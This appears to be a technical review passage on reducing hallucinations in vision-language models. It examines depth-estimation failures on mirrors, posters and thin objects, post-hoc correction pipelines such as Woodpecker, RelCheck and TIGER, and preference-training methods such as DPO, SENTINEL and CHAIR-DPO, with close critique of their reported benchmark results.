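Depth models often predict the depth of what is visible in a mirror or through a window, not the depth of the surface itself. Suppose a mirror hangs 2 m from the camera and reflects a person standing 3 m in front of it. The reflection looks 5 m away, so a program may reject the true claim that the mirror is nearer than a plant at 3 m.

In *GIFT*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how glass and mirrors affect depth estimates by photographing the objects, then covering their surfaces with matte paint or stickers and photographing them again. They used each model's own prediction for the covered surface as the reference. The average relative error on the glass and mirrors was 7.4% for Depth Anything V2 Large, compared with 3.1% over the whole image. The corresponding errors were 14.8% and 7.8% for VGGT, and 19.6% and 10.9% for Metric3D V2. Because the reference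 differs for each model, these figures indicate how much worse a model does on these surfaces, but not which model is best.

Fan and colleagues then trained the models to predict the same depth for a surface when only the reflection or the background changed. This cut Depth Anything V2's error on glass and mirrors from 7.4% to 4.8%. On Booster, an independent dataset with stereo depth measurements, a related error measure fell by 37.7% for Depth Anything V2 and 18.2% for VGGT, but the results for Metric3D V2 were mixed.

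The Booster results also show that a model's overall rank poorly predicts its accuracy on these scenes. Depth Pro 2 estimated depth to within a factor of 1.25 for 65.7% of pixels when given the true focal length and 43.1% without it. UniK3D did so for 73.5% with the focal length and 73.8% without it. These figures cover whole images, including ordinary surfaces.

*NTIRE 2025 Challenge on HR Depth* (2025) notes that the definition of depth becomes ambiguous for mirrors and transparent surfaces, though a robot that has to grasp a glass needs the depth of the glass. For text claims, the depth needed depends on the noun. Checking "The vase is behind the glass door" requires the depth of the door, but the pixels inside the door's mask may give the depth of the vase. If the detector finds a mirror or a window among the objects, it is safer to leave the claim undecided.

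### Pictures within pictures and bare surfaces

Jiang and colleagues ran the 11 designs, with the true focal length, on recordings of boards covered with posters and other printed material. Ten of the models reproduced the shape of the boards almost perfectly, so the pictures did not mislead them into predicting the depth of the pictured scenes. But all 11 placed the boards too near, typically by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3. A poster 2 m away would thus appear to be about 0.9 to 1.1 m away. Boards without printing showed no such consistent error, but they came from separate recordings, so the experiment does not prove that the printing caused the difference.

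Correctly estimating a painting's flat shape does not help check a claim about something depicted in it. If the detector mistakes a painted ship for a real one, the depth measured in the ship's box is that of the painting. The check would then support "a ship is behind the sofa" if the painting hangs behind the sofa.

Scenes without familiar objects are also difficult. In HAMMER, a robot arm filmed the same tables from the same positions with and without objects on them. The 11 models' average failure rate was 49% for the empty tables and 30% for the tables with objects. Every model failed on the same ten images, all of empty tables, and on these MoGe-2 overestimated depth by a factor of 1.6 to 4.0. A checker should therefore rarely judge a claim such as "the wall is three metres away" when the room is almost empty.

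### Thin objects and edges

Depth maps tend to blur at the edges of objects, and thin objects are almost entirely edge. In *Plausible Is Not Proven*, Ali, Rayyan and colleagues (2026) examined the errors of Depth Anything V2 Small on 654 indoor photographs. After they corrected the scale and shift of its predictions, 97.3% of pixels were within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth. The rest formed 6,325 separate regions. A program attributed 3,015 of these to object boundaries and 965 to thin objects, but the counts are weak evidence of what caused the errors because the program's labels agreed with the judgement of five human raters no better than chance.

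In a second test, which is more useful for checking, most of the strongest model's boundary errors disappeared when Ali and colleagues allowed a tolerance of two pixels. Removing a two-pixel strip from the edge of each mask before pooling should therefore avoid many bad depth values. It would also remove all of a chair leg four pixels wide, leaving the program with no depth to compare, so the program should give no verdict in that case.

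Newer models produce sharper edges but still miss many. Hu and colleagues compared predicted depth edges with measured ones using an F1 score, where 100 is perfect. On the indoor Middlebury images, Depth Pro 2 scored 21.9, and only three of the other 21 models scored above 10.

### Unusual lenses and cropped images

The back-projection formula assumes an ordinary lens that keeps straight lines straight. A fisheye lens bends them, so the formula gives wrong sideways positions even when the depth is correct. UniK3D is designed for both kinds of lens. Cropping an ordinary photograph causes a smaller error if a program assumes that the optical centre is still in the middle of the image. Cutting 200 pixels from the left of a 1280-pixel-wide image moves the optical centre to pixel 440, while the middle of the new image is at pixel 540. The program would then measure the dog and the chair in the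 example as 1.56 m apart instead of 1.64 m.

The accuracy of depth models also depends on the cameras in their training data. *FoundationGeo* (2026) reports that some depth models excel in a narrow range of conditions but degrade sharply elsewhere, and treats robustness to camera changes as a main aim. Jiang and colleagues report that the paper attributes most of the remaining error on four datasets, including HAMMER, to focal lengths unlike those in training.

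Their own results suggest that a wrong estimate of the focal length is not the main cause on HAMMER. Given the true focal length, UniK3D still failed on 91% of the images that models from other families found hardest, compared with 27% of the rest. Too little variety of focal lengths in the training data could still contribute, but they did not test this. They also reprojected every image to put the optical centre in the middle, so their evaluation does not measure the effect of cropping.

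### Adding a second depth model

Two depth models can agree and still be wrong, as two detectors can, because they tend to fail on the same images. On HAMMER and DIODE, Jiang and colleagues found that the failures of different models had an average correlation of 0.23 to 0.24, even among images of the same scene. With a correlation of 0.23, two models that each fail on 10% of images would both fail on about 3%, compared with 1% if their errors were independent.

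The models also tend to be wrong in the same direction. On images where at least six of the 11 designs failed, an average of 92% of the failing models made the same kind of error, either too near or too far. Two models may therefore both estimate that an empty table is three metres away when it is less than two. If they disagree, that is a good reason not to judge the distance in metres, but agreement adds less confidence than it appears to. A known length in the scene is better evidence of scale.

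## Correcting an answer with the checker's findings

After checking the claims in an answer, a program can use the findings to correct the text. It usually gives a language model the original answer and a list of findings, such as "There is no bottle", and asks it to change whatever the findings contradict. Because the correction happens after the VLM has finished writing, this method works on any VLM without retraining, even one available only through an API.

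### Woodpecker

Woodpecker, which Yin and colleagues released in 2023, established this design. It has five stages. In the example below, the VLM has written, "Three people sit at a table with a bottle, and a dog lies to the left of the table." The photograph shows two people, no bottle, and a dog on the right.

| Stage | Tool | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List the main objects | GPT-3.5 | Person, table, bottle, dog |
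| 2. Write questions | A template for presence and number, GPT-3.5 for everything else | "Is there any bottle in the image? How many are there?", "Where is the dog?" |
| 3. Answer them | Grounding DINO for presence and number, the VLM BLIP-2 for everything else | Two people, one table, no bottle, one dog, which is right of the table |
| 4. Turn the answers into statements | Templates for presence and number, a small language model for everything else | "There is no bottle." "The dog is to the right of the table." |
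| 5. Rewrite the text | GPT-3.5 | "Two people sit at a table, and a dog lies to the right of the table." |

Woodpecker's last stage prompts GPT-3.5 to change as little as possible but also allows it to "enrich" the text with the findings. Woodpecker can therefore add statements as well as correct them, and any detector error in the findings can become a new error in the text.

Yin and colleagues tested Woodpecker on four VLMs with 300 POPE questions per setting. The table gives accuracy before and after correction.

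| VLM | Random | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 86.0% → 87.7% | 73.3% → 80.7% |
| Otter | 72.3% → 86.7% | 66.7% → 83.0% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 62.0% → 86.3% | 56.3% → 81.0% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 54.7% → 85.3% | 55.0% → 82.3% |

Correction narrowed the gap between the best and worst models on the random questions from 31 points to about two. The corrected scores are similar because Grounding DINO effectively determines the final answer, whichever VLM answered first. LLaVA gained the least because it was already about as accurate as the detector. Its wrong "yes" answers to random questions fell from 18 to 5, but its wrong "no" answers rose from 24 to 32, for a net gain of five correct answers out of 300.

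On MME, correction raised LLaVA's score from 95.0 to 160.0 for count and from 78.3 to 155.0 for colour, but only from 53.3 to 55.0 for position. Yin and colleagues suggest that BLIP-2 was poor at judging positions and that GPT-3.5 could not work them out from box coordinates. They also applied Woodpecker to an artificial model that always answers "yes", to see which tool produced each gain. The detector accounted for most of the improvement in existence and count, and BLIP-2 for the improvement in colour. After correction, 79.2% of this model's answers were right.

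In *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested Woodpecker independently on descriptions of 100 images and got less favourable results. It caught 59.1% of the false claims, and 41% of the corrected descriptions were free of errors. They attribute this partly to false alarms from Grounding DINO. Their own system, ConfLVLM, removes every claim that scores below a calibrated threshold. It caught 95.3% of the false claims and left 90% of descriptions free of errors.

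But ConfLVLM achieves this by deleting a lot of true text. Its F1 for LLaVA-1.5 implies only about a third of the claims it removed were false. In one example, it reduced a description of a bathroom with a bathtub, toilet, sink, plant and mirror to one sentence saying the overall atmosphere appeared clean and well-maintained. Li, Yan and colleagues do not penalise omissions, so their measure favours such deletion over Woodpecker's attempt to repair the text.

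### RelCheck

Patil and colleagues built RelCheck in 2026 to correct errors about relations between objects, which Woodpecker handles poorly. RelCheck keeps Woodpecker's first four stages but uses GPT-5.4-mini instead of BLIP-2 to answer the attribute questions. It also adds two kinds of evidence about relations.

The first addition is a scene graph from RelTR, a model that takes an image and predicts triples such as (cat, wearing, hat). RelTR does not receive the VLM's answer, so the answer cannot influence its triples. RelCheck keeps triples with a confidence of at least 0.30. The other addition is box geometry, which uses the positions of Grounding DINO's boxes to determine whether one object is left of, right of, above or below another.

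These sources can disagree, so the prompt tells the language model that rewrites the text, GPT-5.4, how far to rely on each one.

| Priority | Evidence | Source | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Number of objects | Grounding DINO | Highly reliable when there are few objects |
| 2 | Attributes | GPT-5.4-mini | Reliable if the detection was correct |
| 3 | Relations | RelTR | Reliable for the relations it returns, but a missing triple proves nothing |
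| 4 | Left, right, above, below | Box geometry | Reliable for well-separated objects, to be ignored for "in front of" and "behind" |

If a triple contradicts the text but an object or attribute finding supports it, GPT-5.4 should keep the text. For every edit, GPT-5.4 also records the source that prompted it, the contradicting evidence, and whether its confidence is high or medium.

In one example, LLaVA answers "yes" when asked if a car is on the left side of a fire hydrant. The bounding boxes show the car on the right, and RelCheck changes the answer to "no". In another, LLaVA describes people sitting outside a café as "walking down the street". RelTR returns (people, sitting, sidewalk), and GPT-5.4-mini also reports that they are sitting. Patil and colleagues present this as a success for the scene graph, but GPT-5.4 attributes the edit to GPT-5.4-mini's finding.

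RelCheck accepts a correction only if its Levenshtein distance from the original answer is between 3 and 50, and otherwise returns the original. This distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. The upper limit is meant to prevent complete rewrites, which could introduce new hallucinations, and the lower limit excludes trivial changes.

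But character counts are a poor measure of how much a correction matters. RelCheck would accept changing "left" to "right", which takes four edits, but would reject changing "3 dogs" to "2 dogs" (one edit) or "there is a dog" to "there is no dog" (two edits) if that were the only change. Corrections to long captions can also exceed the upper limit. Correcting the people, the bottle and the dog's position in the Woodpecker example takes about 25 edits, so a caption with three sentences like it would need about 75, and RelCheck would return it uncorrected. The limits may work better for the answers in Patil and colleagues' tests, which were at most 50 tokens long, than for detailed descriptions.

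### How detector misses become wrong answers

Patil and colleagues tested RelCheck on LLaVA v1 13B, a VLM from 2023, and compared it with their own version of Woodpecker, which used GPT-5.4-mini to rewrite the text. The adversarial POPE setting had 500 questions, half about objects that were present. Their reported precision and recall convert to these approximate counts:

| System | Wrong "yes" (250 absent objects) | Wrong "no" (250 present objects) | Accuracy |
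|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA alone | 184 | 5 | 62.2% |
| Woodpecker-style system | 46 | 52 | 80.4% |
| RelCheck | 42 | 51 | 81.4% |

The Woodpecker-style system removed about 138 wrong "yes" answers and added about 47 wrong "no" answers. LLaVA alone almost never answered "no" when the object was in the image, but after correction the answer was "no" in about one in five of these cases. On the random questions, where the absent objects are easier to reject, 52 of the 64 remaining errors were wrong "no" answers.

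When Grounding DINO doesn't detect an object, Woodpecker concludes that the object is absent, so a missed detection can turn a correct "yes" into a "no". Answers shifted the same way in Yin and colleagues' results for mPLUG-Owl on adversarial questions, where wrong "yes" answers fell from 126 to 26 out of 150 and wrong "no" answers rose from 5 to 31.

RelCheck's scene graph could recover some of these objects, since a triple such as (fork, on, table) is evidence of a fork. But wrong "no" answers fell only from 52 to 51. This may be partly because RelCheck gives the detector's count priority over the scene graph's triples.

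Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the questions concern absent objects. In POPE it is half the time. Suppose a share *a* of the questions concerns absent objects and the error rates in the table stay the same. The Woodpecker-style system then improves accuracy only if

a × (184 − 46)/250 > (1 − a) × (52 − 5)/250,

which means that *a* must be above about 25%. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B's captions, only about 7% of the asserted objects were absent, so the same correction could reduce accuracy there. Some users might still accept this if a false "yes" is much more costly to them than a false "no".

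### Counts and positions on MME

The table gives Patil and colleagues' scores on the MME hallucination subset, where each subtask has a maximum of 200.

| Subtask | LLaVA alone | Woodpecker-style system | RelCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 130.0 | 185.0 | 195.0 |
| Count | 58.3 | 146.7 | 146.7 |
| Position | 50.0 | 103.3 | 135.0 |
| Colour | 55.0 | 150.0 | 153.3 |
| Total | 293.3 | 585.0 | 630.0 |

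The Woodpecker-style system achieves 291.7 of the 336.7 points that RelCheck gains over LLaVA alone. The two systems tie on count because both take the number of objects from the same detector, and triples and geometry add no information about that number.

RelCheck does better on position questions. Patil and colleagues started from the Woodpecker-style system and changed one component at a time. Using GPT-5.4 to rewrite the text added 1.7 points, box geometry added 16.7, and the scene graph added another 13.3. Geometry produced evidence for 52 of the 60 position questions, so it plausibly caused much of that gain.

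The gain on the other subtasks is harder to explain. Adding geometry raised the total by 38.3 points, from 580.0 to 618.3, and more than 21 of those points came from existence and colour. Geometric evidence was available for only five of the 120 questions in those two subtasks. Five questions can add that many points only if all of them change from wrong to right and nearly all complete a pair. Random variation in GPT-5.4's output could also explain the gain, and it could have affected the position scores too.

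Each subtask has only 30 images, so RelCheck's 31.7-point lead on position comes from five more correct answers out of 60 (45 instead of 40). Its 45-point lead across all four subtasks comes from seven more correct answers out of 240.

Patil and colleagues report that RelCheck is significantly more accurate than a version of itself without the scene graph and geometry (p = 0.025, McNemar's test). The test uses only the questions that one system gets right and the other gets wrong, and calculates how likely a split at least that uneven would be if both systems were equally accurate. In the comparison with the Woodpecker-style system, RelCheck was right on 21 of the 35 questions that only one of the two systems got right. The same kind of test gives a p of about 0.3, so this comparison does not establish that RelCheck is better than the Woodpecker-style system.

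On position questions alone, RelCheck had 13 wins and 8 losses. In all eight losses, the boxes gave the correct direction, but GPT-5.4 did not apply it because of conflicting evidence. A fixed rule that took the direction directly from the boxes would have answered all eight correctly, so it may be safer for simple left-right questions than a language model that has to weigh several sources.

GPT-5.4-mini's role also makes it hard to credit the detector with the improvement. Yin and colleagues' original system, which used BLIP-2 and GPT-3.5, barely improved LLaVA's position score. Patil and colleagues' version of the same design, still with Grounding DINO, raised it from 50.0 to 103.3. The stronger models are the most likely reason, although the two versions of LLaVA also performed differently before correction. GPT-5.4-mini may well have been able to answer the MME questions by itself, but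 the comparison did not test this. If it scored above 630.0 alone, anyone with access to it would have little reason to use it to correct LLaVA instead of asking it the question directly.

### Repairing one fact at a time

A system can also try to correct an answer without an outside checker by asking the VLM to criticise and revise its own text. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Correction Can Amplify Hallucinations*, argue that this can increase hallucinations because the VLM's earlier claims are part of its input when it processes the image again. When they tested this kind of feedback on captions from Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, CHAIRs rose from 7.0% to 8.0%. BERTScore, which measures how similar a caption is to human captions, fell from 0.588 to 0.528.

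The evidence that self-correction increases hallucination is mixed. The one-point rise is about as large as the variation between runs. With the same feedback, CHAIRs rose from 8.0% to 10.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5, stayed at 12.0% for GPT-5.5, and fell from 3.0% to 1.7% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Their alternative, TIGER, has the VLM list facts about the image as triples before it writes the caption. It then extracts triples from the caption separately and compares the two lists. For a caption triple *f* and an image triple *g*, let σₛ, σₚ and σₒ be the similarities between their subjects, predicates and objects, each from 0 to 1. TIGER calculates

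match(f, g) = (σₛ + σₚ + σₒ)/3

conflict(f, g) = ½(σₛ + σₚ) × (1 − σₒ).

The support for a claim is its best match with any image triple, and its conflict score is the highest conflict with any of them. Related claims can also lend each other support, because the extraction may have missed a fact. The risk is

risk = (1 − support) + λ × conflict,

where λ is 0.5 for captions. Suppose a caption says that a tow rope is attached to a boat, while the image list says that it is attached to an unseen source. The subjects and predicates match exactly, and the objects have a similarity of, say, 0.1. If this is the closest image triple and no other claim adds support, the support is 0.7, the conflict is 0.9, and the risk is 0.3 + 0.45 = 0.75.

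TIGER sends the riskiest 20% of claims back to the VLM with the image. The VLM may correct a flagged claim, keep it if the image supports it, or delete it if it cannot be verified. The rest of the caption should stay the same apart from small changes to keep it coherent. The process repeats for up to five rounds.

The formula works better for contradictions than for claims that something exists. "There is a boat" becomes (boat, exists in, image), which shares its predicate and object with (dog, exists in, image). The boat claim's support is therefore at least two thirds whenever the image list contains any triple of this form, even if the image has no boat.

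TIGER reduced CHAIRs from 7.0% to 5.0% for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and raised BERTScore to 0.643. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the VLM's list of image facts with Grounding DINO's detections, CHAIRs was 5.5%, but BERTScore reached only 0.615. They attribute the difference to the detections' lack of attributes, relations and counts, which left the VLM with less evidence for checking other claims.

Errors in the list had little effect. Deleting 30% of the image facts gave a CHAIRs of 5.4%, and adding the same proportion of facts from other images gave 5.3%. Zhao and colleagues note that the VLM receives the image again during each repair and can recover missing facts. Much of the benefit may therefore come from rechecking a few claims against the image, and less from the accuracy of the list that selects them.

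Zhao and colleagues also compared TIGER with a version of Woodpecker. The Woodpecker version raised CHAIRs from 7.0% to 10.0% for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, but lowered it from 12.0% to 8.0% for GPT-5.5 and from 8.0% to 6.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

When Grounding DINO finds no bottle, the original Woodpecker writes "There is no bottle", but this version writes no finding about it. The VLM may still remove the bottle, because the prompt for the final rewrite includes an instruction to drop unsupported assertions. But this version is less likely than the original to delete an object that the detector missed, and more likely to leave a hallucinated one in the caption. It also sends attribute questions to Grounding DINO instead of a VLM, although the detector may return a blue car when prompted for a "red car". Its results are therefore weak evidence about how the original Woodpecker would perform on the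 same models.

### Restricting the edit or correcting earlier

Another way to limit new errors is to let the language model delete text but not add any. In *HaloProbe* (2026), a program marks suspected hallucinated objects, and a language model removes them from the caption. The model may make small grammatical repairs, but it must not introduce objects or change unmarked content. This prevents a correction from adding a hallucination, but the model still removes real objects that were marked by mistake.

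Correction also takes time. *Rethinking Visual Neglect* (2026) estimates that systems of this type need three to five sequential model calls per answer. In Zhao and colleagues' test, writing a caption took 38.5 seconds with Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, 199.3 seconds with TIGER, and 245.9 seconds with their version of Woodpecker. Limiting TIGER to three rounds reduced its time to 133 seconds and gave a CHAIRs score of 5.5%.

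Editing a hallucination out of a finished caption leaves any later text that it influenced. *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature* (2026) describes a method that checks each object as the VLM writes it. If a small verifier rates the object as high risk, the system goes back to the point before the word, blocks the object and its synonyms, and has the VLM continue from there. At one setting, this lowered the CHAIR score on AMBER by 43.6% while keeping 99.6% of the correctly mentioned objects. The method needs control over the VLM's decoding, so it cannot correct text from a model that returns only finished answers.

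## Building preference pairs from the checker's verdicts

A developer can use the checker before release to sort a VLM's own sentences into better and worse ones, then train the VLM on preference pairs built from them. Each pair has two answers to the same image and prompt, with one marked as better. The trained VLM can then answer without a detector, which avoids the delay of correcting each answer individually.

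A checker's mistakes can also have a wider effect in training than in correction. Repeatedly missing faucets during training can teach the VLM to stop mentioning them in any photograph, whereas a missed faucet during correction affects one answer about one photograph.

### The DPO loss

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a model directly on such pairs, without a separate model that scores answers. Let x be the image and prompt, y_w the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. The loss for one pair is

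L = −log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] ),

and training lowers its average over all pairs.

- π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.
- π_ref(y | x) is the probability from a frozen copy of the model made before training. Each ratio therefore measures how much more or less likely training has made an answer.
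- β sets how much a change in these ratios counts.
- σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The closer it is to 1, the smaller the loss.

Before training, both ratios are 1, so the loss is −log 0.5 ≈ 0.693. Suppose training makes the preferred answer 1.5 times as likely and the rejected answer half as likely. The logarithms of the two ratios then differ by log 3 ≈ 1.10. With β = 0.1, the loss falls to −log σ(0.11) ≈ 0.640.

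A lower β pushes the model further from its starting point. For σ to reach 0.9, the first ratio must be 9^(1/β) times the second, which is 81 times for β = 0.5 and about 59,000 times for β = 0.2. The loss depends only on the size of the first ratio relative to the second, so it can fall even when both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor.

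No term in the loss tests whether an answer is true. That information enters only through the checker's choice of which answer to prefer.

### SENTINEL

Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*, built SENTINEL to stop hallucinations where they begin. In descriptions of 300 COCO images, they found that hallucinated objects became more common, and real ones less common, as the text went on. Removing the hallucinated objects from the second sentence also reduced hallucinations in the sentences after it. SENTINEL therefore compares single sentences instead of whole descriptions:

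1. Give the VLM the image, the prompt and the sentences accepted so far, called the context. Sample several candidates for the next sentence.
2. Extract the objects in each candidate with the FACTUAL parser, and drop abstract nouns such as feelings and quantities.
3. Search the image for each object with Grounding DINO and with YOLO-World, another open-vocabulary detector.
4. Label an object factual if both detectors find it, hallucinated if neither does, and uncertain if they disagree.
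5. Pair a sentence that contains only factual objects with one that contains a hallucinated object.
6. Add the clean sentence to the context and repeat until the description ends.

Suppose the context is "Two people sit at a table." The candidates might be:

| Candidate | Grounding DINO | YOLO-World | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dog lies beside the table | Finds both objects | Finds both objects | Preferred |
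| A bottle stands on the table | No bottle | No bottle | Rejected |
| A cup stands on the table | Finds a cup | No cup | None |
| There is a chair | Finds a chair | Finds a chair | Clean, but unrelated to the context |

The program pairs the dog sentence with the bottle sentence, and the context becomes "Two people sit at a table. A dog lies beside the table." It chooses the dog sentence over the chair sentence because the table is already in the context. Building pairs only from unrelated clean sentences gave a similar hallucination rate (4.6% compared with 4.3%) but required 14,000 pairs instead of 8,600.

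The loss is the DPO loss with the context added to the input x. Both answers in a pair share this context, so its probability cancels out and the program scores only the new sentence.

For LLaVA-1.5-7B, Peng and colleagues made the 8,600 pairs from about 4,000 photographs, without using any human annotations of them.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, descriptions with a hallucination | 52.7% | 4.3% |
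| Object HalBench, hallucinated mentions | 28.0% | 2.6% |
| AMBER, descriptions with a hallucination | 35.5% | 14.6% |
| VQAv2, questions about photographs | 78.5 | 78.4 |
| TextVQA, questions about text in images | 58.2 | 58.2 |
| ScienceQA, science questions with images | 66.8 | 69.2 |
| MM-Vet, open questions scored by GPT-4 | 31.0 | 32.6 |

The hallucination rate on Object HalBench fell without a loss of general ability. TPO, an earlier preference method in the same comparison, reached a similar 5.6% on Object HalBench, but its VQAv2 score fell to 75.9 and its MM-Vet score to 25.7. The improvement was smaller on AMBER, which has annotations for many more kinds of object, and about one description in seven still contained a hallucination.

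Peng and colleagues also tried using Grounding DINO to filter sentences as the VLM generated them. The VLM sampled five candidates for each sentence and continued from one whose objects the detector had all found in the image. This lowered the hallucination rate on Object HalBench only to 33.5%, while training on pairs labelled by Grounding DINO alone lowered it to 14.3%. Training can change which objects the VLM mentions, whereas a filter can only choose among the candidates it receives. The trained VLM may recognize objects better, or it may simply mention fewer doubtful ones.

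### Which parts of SENTINEL matter

The next table shows the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's Object HalBench descriptions that contained a hallucination after Peng and colleagues changed one part of the method.

| Version | Rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 4.3% |
| GPT-4 rewrites both sentences in each pair | 4.8% |
| Pairs only from the first hallucination in a description | 5.3% |
| Context extended with the VLM's ordinary output | 8.6% |
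| Context extended with hallucinated sentences | 14.3% |
| Uncertain objects treated as hallucinated | 8.3% |
| Uncertain objects treated as factual | 10.3% |
| Standard DPO on whole descriptions | 10.1% |

Half a point on 300 descriptions is one or two descriptions, so the result for rewritten pairs is weak evidence by itself. But rewriting also lowered the MM-Vet score from 32.6 to 31.3, which removed most of the gain from training. Peng and colleagues found that the rewritten sentences were less like the VLM's own writing, and that training on them made both the preferred and the rejected sentences much less likely.

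The context had a much larger effect. With hallucinated sentences in the context, the rate was ten points higher than with clean ones, even though the loss does not include the context. Training on whole descriptions also worked less well. A clean description and a hallucinated one differ in many words that have nothing to do with hallucination, and DPO changes the probability of all of them.

A separate comparison tested the detectors:

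| Detector | Rate |
|---|---|
| OmDet | 19.3% |
| Grounding DINO | 14.3% |
| YOLO-World | 12.3% |
| Grounding DINO and YOLO-World | 6.6% |

The last row uses the same two detectors as the full method but has a rate of 6.6% instead of 4.3%. Peng and colleagues do not explain the difference, so the fairest estimate of what the second detector adds is the drop within this table from 12.3% to 6.6%. Much of that benefit probably comes from leaving out objects on which the detectors disagree. When the program still used both detectors but forced those objects into one category or the other, the rate rose to 8.3% or 10.3%, depending on the category.

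### Newer models and missing objects

Peng and colleagues repeated the process with five newer VLMs, each trained on pairs from its own sentences.

| VLM | Object HalBench | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 15.3% → 5.0% | 40.9 → 45.4 |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 13.7% → 4.0% | 47.8 → 48.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 15.3% → 2.3% | 49.4 → 49.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 14.3% → 4.8% | 62.7 → 62.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 15.0% → 4.7% | 72.0 → 72.2 |

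The method still works on VLMs that hallucinate less to begin with, but they have less room to improve. The hallucination rate fell by 92% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and by 69% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the newest model tested, from early 2025. All the 7B models ended between 4.3% and 5.0%, regardless of their starting rates. Errors in the detectors or the benchmark may keep the rate from falling further.

AMBER's Cover score would show whether the trained VLMs simply name fewer objects, but Peng and colleagues report only AMBER's hallucination measures for descriptions. They also had GPT-4o-mini rate the level of detail, which rose from 8.21 to 8.32 out of 10. But the rating prompt contained only the description, so GPT-4o-mini could not tell what the description left out.

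One of their examples, a photograph of a bathroom, illustrates the problem. The original LLaVA-1.5 listed a bathtub, one sink, a shower, a mirror, several bottles, a toothbrush and a cup. The trained version described a mirror and two sinks. GPT-4V also described two sinks, so training seems to have corrected that error. But GPT-4V also described a glass shower enclosure, which the trained version did not mention. A single example cannot establish how often such omissions occur.

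### CHAIR-DPO

Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization*, used a simpler method, CHAIR-DPO, and did measure how many real objects the VLM still mentioned. They took prompts and images from LLaVA's training conversations and had the VLM write two answers to each. DETR, a detector limited to COCO's 80 categories, supplied the list of objects in the image. They then calculated CHAIRi, the share of mentioned objects that are hallucinated, for each answer and marked the one with the lower score as preferred.

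Suppose an image contains a person, a table, a dog, a chair and a cup, and DETR finds all of them. Four possible answers mention these objects:

| Answer | Objects mentioned | CHAIRi |
|---|---|---|
| A | Person, table | 0 |
| B | Person, table, dog, chair, cup | 0 |
| C | Person, table, dog, chair, bottle | 0.20 |
| D | Person, bottle | 0.50 |

If the VLM writes C and D, the program prefers C even though it contains a hallucination. If it writes A and C, the program prefers A, although C names two more real objects. If it writes A and B, their scores are equal because the ranking does not reward completeness, so the program discards the pair even though B is more detailed.

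Discarding ties removed nearly 90% of the data and left about 70,000 pairs for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 77,000 for LLaVA-MORE-8B, a related VLM with a newer language model. The table's first and last columns give the share of descriptions that contain a hallucination.

| Model | AMBER | AMBER Cover | Object HalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 35.0% | 51.7% | 47.4% |
| Trained, β = 0.5 | 18.4% | 48.7% | 20.1% |
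| Trained, β = 0.3 | 16.2% | 47.4% | 13.1% |
| Trained, β = 0.2 | 14.7% | 46.6% | 8.6% |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 38.4% | 53.2% | 50.5% |
| Trained, β = 0.2 | 14.2% | 49.7% | 9.2% |

For LLaVA-1.5-7B, each reduction in β lowered both the hallucination rate and Cover. At β = 0.2, the VLM hallucinated in 58% fewer AMBER descriptions and mentioned about 10% fewer of the annotated objects. Many users would accept that tradeoff. The system from *Generate, but Verify* lost more coverage in the same comparison. Its hallucination rate was 10.2%, but its Cover fell to 26.9%.

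The effect on other abilities depended on the model. LLaVA-1.5-7B improved on MME and changed little on four other general benchmarks. LLaVA-MORE-8B fell from 1531.5 to 1412.6 on the perception part of MME, from 76.3 to 74.2 on ScienceQA, and from 61.8 to 59.0 on a test of diagrams. Compagnoni and colleagues consider these declines acceptable given the drop in hallucinations.

AMBER is the fairest of these tests for CHAIR-DPO, because Object HalBench uses nearly the same formula and categories as CHAIR-DPO's training signal. On AMBER, CHAIR-DPO and SENTINEL performed almost equally with LLaVA-1.5-7B, with hallucinations in 14.7% and 14.6% of descriptions, respectively. SENTINEL needed about an eighth as many preference pairs. But CHAIR-DPO's single detector, with 80 categories, worked about as well as SENTINEL's two open-vocabulary detectors, which suggests that both methods partly teach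 the model general caution about naming objects.

### SpatialReasoner-R1

In *Fine-Grained Preference Optimization Improves Spatial Reasoning in VLMs*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied preference training to questions about position, size and distance. Their model, SpatialReasoner-R1, describes the image, reasons in numbered steps and then answers. The questions refer to marked regions of the image, so the system does not need a detector to find the objects.

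**Generating answers.** Some candidate answers come from a tree search that builds the reasoning one step at a time. Several VLMs propose a next step, and two judge models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, rate each proposal +1, 0 or −1 on its description, spatial accuracy and logic. To rate spatial accuracy, the judges also receive an estimated depth map. The search drops proposals with a negative total and continues from the most promising ones, but also tries some it has rarely explored.

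For each question, Shen and colleagues collected eight answers, two each from this search, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and an earlier version of SpatialReasoner-R1. They built 400,000 pairs by taking the highest-scoring answer to each question as the preferred one and the lowest-scoring answer as the rejected one.

Another 100,000 pairs each contain a good answer and a copy with only the conclusion changed, for example from 11 metres to 10. These pairs teach a very fine distinction. The test benchmark accepts any number within 25% of the truth, so it would count both 11 and 10 metres as correct.

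**Scoring.** Each answer has two parts, a description and the reasoning, and each part receives two scores from 0 to 4. The description is scored on how well it matches the image, and the reasoning on its logic. Each part also receives a depth-guided score for its spatial claims, which brings its maximum total to 8.

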